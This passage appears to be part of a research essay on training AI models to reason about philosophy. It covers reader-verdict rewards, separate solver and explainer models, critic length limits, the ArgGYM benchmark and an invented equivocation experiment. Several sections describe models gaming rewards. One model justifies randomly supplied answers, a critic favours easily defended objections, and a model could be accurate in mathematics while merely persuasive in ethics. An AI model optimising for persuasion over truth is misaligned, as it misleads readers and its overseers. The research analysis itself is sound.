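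A narrower proposal from the forums is to select training methods by testing models on questions that require philosophical reasoning and whose answers the experimenters know but the model can't look up. For example, experimenters could train a model only on texts from before 1900 and ask whether atoms are real or merely a useful fiction. Scientists and philosophers still disagreed about that then, and later evidence settled it.

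### Rewarding the reader's correct verdicts

Developers could reward a justification for leading the reader to the correct verdict, whether that means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues' verifiability score measures finished justifications in much this way. With a for accuracy, and T and F for the shares of right and wrong answers the reader accepts, the average reward is

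R = aT + (1 − a)(1 − F).

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and the reader accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the model earns a reward of 1 when the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, its average reward is 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.72. If more convincing writing leads the reader to accept 60% of wrong answers, the average falls to 0.64. If the model were instead rewarded whenever the reader accepted its answer, the same change would raise the average from 0.64 to 0.72.

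This reward does little to improve the answers themselves. An extra point of accuracy adds only T + F − 1 points to the reward, which is 0.2 in the example and zero if the reader's verdicts are always correct. With such a reader, a model could earn full reward by giving wrong answers and plainly exposing their mistakes, so developers would also have to reward correct answers. The model may also learn slowly, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did under a similar reward.

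In philosophy, calculating this reward requires knowing which answers are right. Developers could avoid this requirement by planting errors in arguments and rewarding justifications that help readers catch them. That would teach the model about errors people already know how to plant, but perhaps not about false premises that everyone accepts.

### Separating the thinker from the explainer

If readers' approval never affects the training of the model that reaches a conclusion, that training doesn't reward the model for choosing conclusions that are easy to defend. Kim and Lee separated a solver from a translator in mathematics and lost almost no accuracy. In philosophy, one model would reach a conclusion, and another would be rewarded for explaining it clearly without changing the conclusion or the reasons for it.

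Developers would still need a way to train the model that forms the view. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes one that does not reward agreement with what people write. If someone writes that torture is wrong, the training data record that this person wrote it. People who disagree about ethics can agree on whether that record is accurate. The model treats the claim that torture is wrong as one possible explanation of why the person wrote it, and estimates how probable the claim is.

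This avoids rewarding the model for repeating popular opinions, but it does not guarantee that the model will arrive at moral truth, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges. People might say that torture is wrong because it is wrong or because their parents taught them that it is. A record of who said what may fit both explanations equally well.

The explaining model might also rationalise whatever view it receives. Rentschler and Roberts tested for this in mathematics. During training they showed the model each problem with its correct answer, and after training they replaced that answer with a random one. One version of the model had been rewarded for answers that matched the answer key, and another for answers that an AI judge considered correct. Both tended to justify the random answer. A third version had been rewarded when the judge thought its solution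 led logically from the question to an answer, even an incorrect one. This version usually did not justify the random answer, and it got more than 80% of the problems right.

Experimenters could give an explaining model random philosophical conclusions in the same way, but the results would be harder to interpret. Sound steps in a grade-school problem lead to one answer, whereas in many philosophical disputes a competent writer can argue for either side from premises that some people accept. A model that defends whichever side it is given may be rationalising, or it may be setting out the case for that side as a good tutor does for students.

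### Giving a critic little space

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques to stop their critic from winning almost every debate. In philosophy, a tight limit would also force the critic to choose which objection to make, and the choice would depend on the reward.

Cooper and colleagues compare two objections to utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most good. One is that the theory conflicts with our intuitions about cases such as the trolley problem, and the other is that it has problems when the amounts of good are infinite. They consider the objection from intuition more central, but the one about infinity is easier to make irrefutable. A critic rewarded only for being hard to refute might therefore always raise the objection about infinity and never the more central one.

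Multiplying an objection's strength by its centrality would give a better reward. Cooper and colleagues combine the two ratings this way when scoring models, because raters differ in how they divide credit between strength and centrality. One text in their dataset argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, lets voters be honest without thinking strategically. In one critique, Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she has to think strategically.

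One rater gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. But the products of their two scores are almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave it 0.35 overall.

Some good objections need a long defence, so a strict length limit favours objections that sound decisive in a sentence. Cooper and colleagues think that obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can find the false step, are at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere. The judge also has to be able to rate strength and centrality. When Claude Opus 4 overrated the worthless objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument, it had done little real thinking. Prompts with worked examples made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some, but not all, mistakes of this kind.

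### Holding a principle to new cases

Courts are expected to apply their stated reasons to later cases, and developers could hold a model to its reasons in a similar way. The model would state the principle behind a verdict, then judge new cases covered by that principle in separate conversations where it couldn't see the statement. It would earn reward when its verdicts matched the principle. Pres and colleagues used this kind of reward to make a model's refusals more consistent with its stated rules.

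Suppose a model answers that people may eat pigs but not dogs, because dogs can form bonds with people. Pigs can too, so this reason doesn't support the distinction. The model has to give a better reason or change one of its verdicts. A reader who saw only the original justification might have missed the problem.

Philosophers do something similar when they test a principle against their intuitions about cases and revise one or the other until they agree. Carlsmith describes this search for "reflective equilibrium" as a typical part of philosophy. But agreement does not show whether to revise the principle or the intuitions. The model would get the same reward for deciding that eating pigs is wrong, deciding that eating dogs is fine, or abandoning the principle. Bentham's Bulldog similarly worries that reasoning in general may make beliefs more coherent without correcting a wrong starting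 point.

A model could also fall back on a vague principle, such as "treat animals with appropriate respect", much as Pres and colleagues' models did with "be safe". Letting an opponent pick the new cases could make this harder.

### Checking the structure of an argument by machine

Many arguments about what to do are defeasible, meaning that they support a conclusion until something defeats them. Suppose you promised to return a friend's knife, so you ought to return it. Someone then tells you that the friend is threatening people, which suggests you should keep it. You later learn that this person habitually lies, so their report is no longer a good reason to believe in the threat, and you once again ought to return the knife.

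*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark and training environment for this kind of reasoning. Each problem contains premises, rules, conflicts and preferences, mostly written in symbols. An argument can attack another argument's premise, its conclusion or the step between them, and a program calculates which claims survive. In six tasks, the model has to analyse an argument, for example by working out the status of each claim. In the other six, it has to change the outcome, for example by adding something that defeats a given claim.

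Only two of the 18 models tested solved more than half of the 1,440 problems. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4%. Models often got most of a problem right but not all of it. For example, on the task of finding each claim's status, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 with partial credit but solved only 35.8% of the problems completely.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, using the program's verdicts as the reward. The table shows the trained model's results on new ArgGYM problems and on three of the thirteen outside tests.

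| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All ArgGYM tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Changing the outcome | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Analysing the argument | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| BoardgameQA (conflicting rules) | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| LogicNMR (rules with exceptions) | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| Belief-R (revising conclusions) | 49.9% | 49.6% |

The model improved far more at changing outcomes than at analysing them. Making a chosen claim win is closer to advocacy than to judgment, even when a program checks every move. A model trained this way might become much better at building a case for either side but only slightly better at judging which case is stronger. Deveci and colleagues did not test this on ordinary moral arguments.

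The gains on outside tests were small and uneven. On Belief-R, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence called for it, either before or after training. Its accuracy on LogicBench's defeasible reasoning questions fell by 2.0 points, with larger drops on some questions about exceptions and priorities. The experiment covered one model and one training run.

The main limitation for philosophy is that someone has to give the program its premises and preferences. In the knife example, assuming the informant is reliable, you should keep the knife if preventing harm outranks keeping promises, and return it if the ranking is reversed. The program can work out the consequences of either ranking, but it can't determine which is right.

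Even the method of comparing arguments is a choice. ArgGYM uses one method that compares the last uncertain steps of two arguments and another that compares their weakest parts, and the two can favour opposite sides.

### Transfer from fields with answer keys

Shulman's proposal works only if good reasoning in fields with checkable answers carries over to philosophy. ArgGYM's results are not very encouraging, since the skills it trained carried over only partly even to other tests of defeasible reasoning. Reasoning, which developers train heavily on mathematics and code, also did not make models much better at judging Cooper and colleagues' critiques.

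Rentschler and Roberts found better evidence of transfer between reading tasks. They trained one model to match the correct answers to ordinary reading questions. They trained a second model the same way but also rewarded it when a judge thought the passage supported its answer, whether or not the answer seemed factually correct. Both models then answered questions about passages that contradicted well-known facts. The second model gave the answer the passage supported 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the first and 28.2% before this training. The second model did somewhat worse on the ordinary questions, averaging 57.0% compared with 62.1%.

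Philosophers also need to reason from premises they don't believe, so this may be a useful habit to train. But two sets of reading questions are much more alike than weather forecasting and ethics are.

In the same study, showing the judge the correct answer to just 1% of the mathematics problems during training largely prevented the late collapse in accuracy. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable. Developers could try to stabilise training on philosophy by mixing in some checkable questions, but the experiment doesn't show that this would work, because the known answers were to the same kind of problem as the rest. A model that can tell mathematics from ethics might learn to be accurate in mathematics and persuasive in ethics.

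The best methods may also differ between the two areas. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that success in checkable fields may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. If so, selecting AIs for their scientific results would either favour those that reason worse about ethics or fail to show which reason better.

Experimenters could test part of this by holding back whole fields. They might choose among training methods using mathematics and forecasting, then see whether the same methods do best on law exams and the dispute about atoms. If the ranking stayed the same in the held-back fields, it would be more reasonable to rely on it in philosophy, although there would still be no answer key to check it against there.

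### An example with a planted equivocation

The following experiment is an invented illustration. It uses Cooper and colleagues' valid argument that Bertie ought to marry Madeline because Aunt Dahlia believes so and all her beliefs are true. The experimenters spell out the second premise, then make a copy that differs by one word:

- Original: All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, meaning that she is never mistaken.
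- Copy: All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, meaning that she is never insincere.

The copy contains an equivocation between two meanings of "true". The conclusion follows only if the word means correct, but here it means genuine. Aunt Dahlia could sincerely believe that Bertie ought to marry Madeline and be wrong.

The experimenters ask a model to justify each version by explaining how the conclusion follows and mentioning any problem it finds. One group of 100 readers sees the original and its justification, and another group of 100 sees the copy and its justification. Each reader judges whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The experimenters then train the model and repeat the test with new readers. The table shows invented results before training and three possible results afterwards. In the table, d' measures how well readers tell the valid argument from the invalid one.

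| Result | Original accepted (of 100) | Copy accepted (of 100) | Correct verdicts (of 200) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.52 |
| After: readers judge better | 80 | 25 | 155 | 1.52 |
| After: readers are more lenient | 85 | 70 | 115 | 0.51 |
| After: readers are stricter | 50 | 30 | 120 | 0.52 |

If readers judged better, the justifications would depend on whether the conclusion follows. The model might have pointed out that sincere beliefs can be wrong, or explained the premise plainly enough for readers to notice this themselves. If readers became more lenient, the training would have improved only the rhetoric. If they became stricter, the model would have made them suspicious of both arguments without helping them tell the two apart.

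A real study would need hundreds of arguments, most with subtler flaws than this one. Some copies should have harmless changes, so that neither the model nor the readers can treat altered wording as a sign of error. The final test should include kinds of fallacy that were absent from training, because otherwise the model might only have learned to look for words with two meanings. Another group of readers should see the arguments without justifications, to show whether the justifications helped.

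This experiment tests whether arguments are valid, not whether their premises are true. No real aunt is right about everything, so a reader can correctly say that the original argument's conclusion follows from its premises and still have no reason to believe it.
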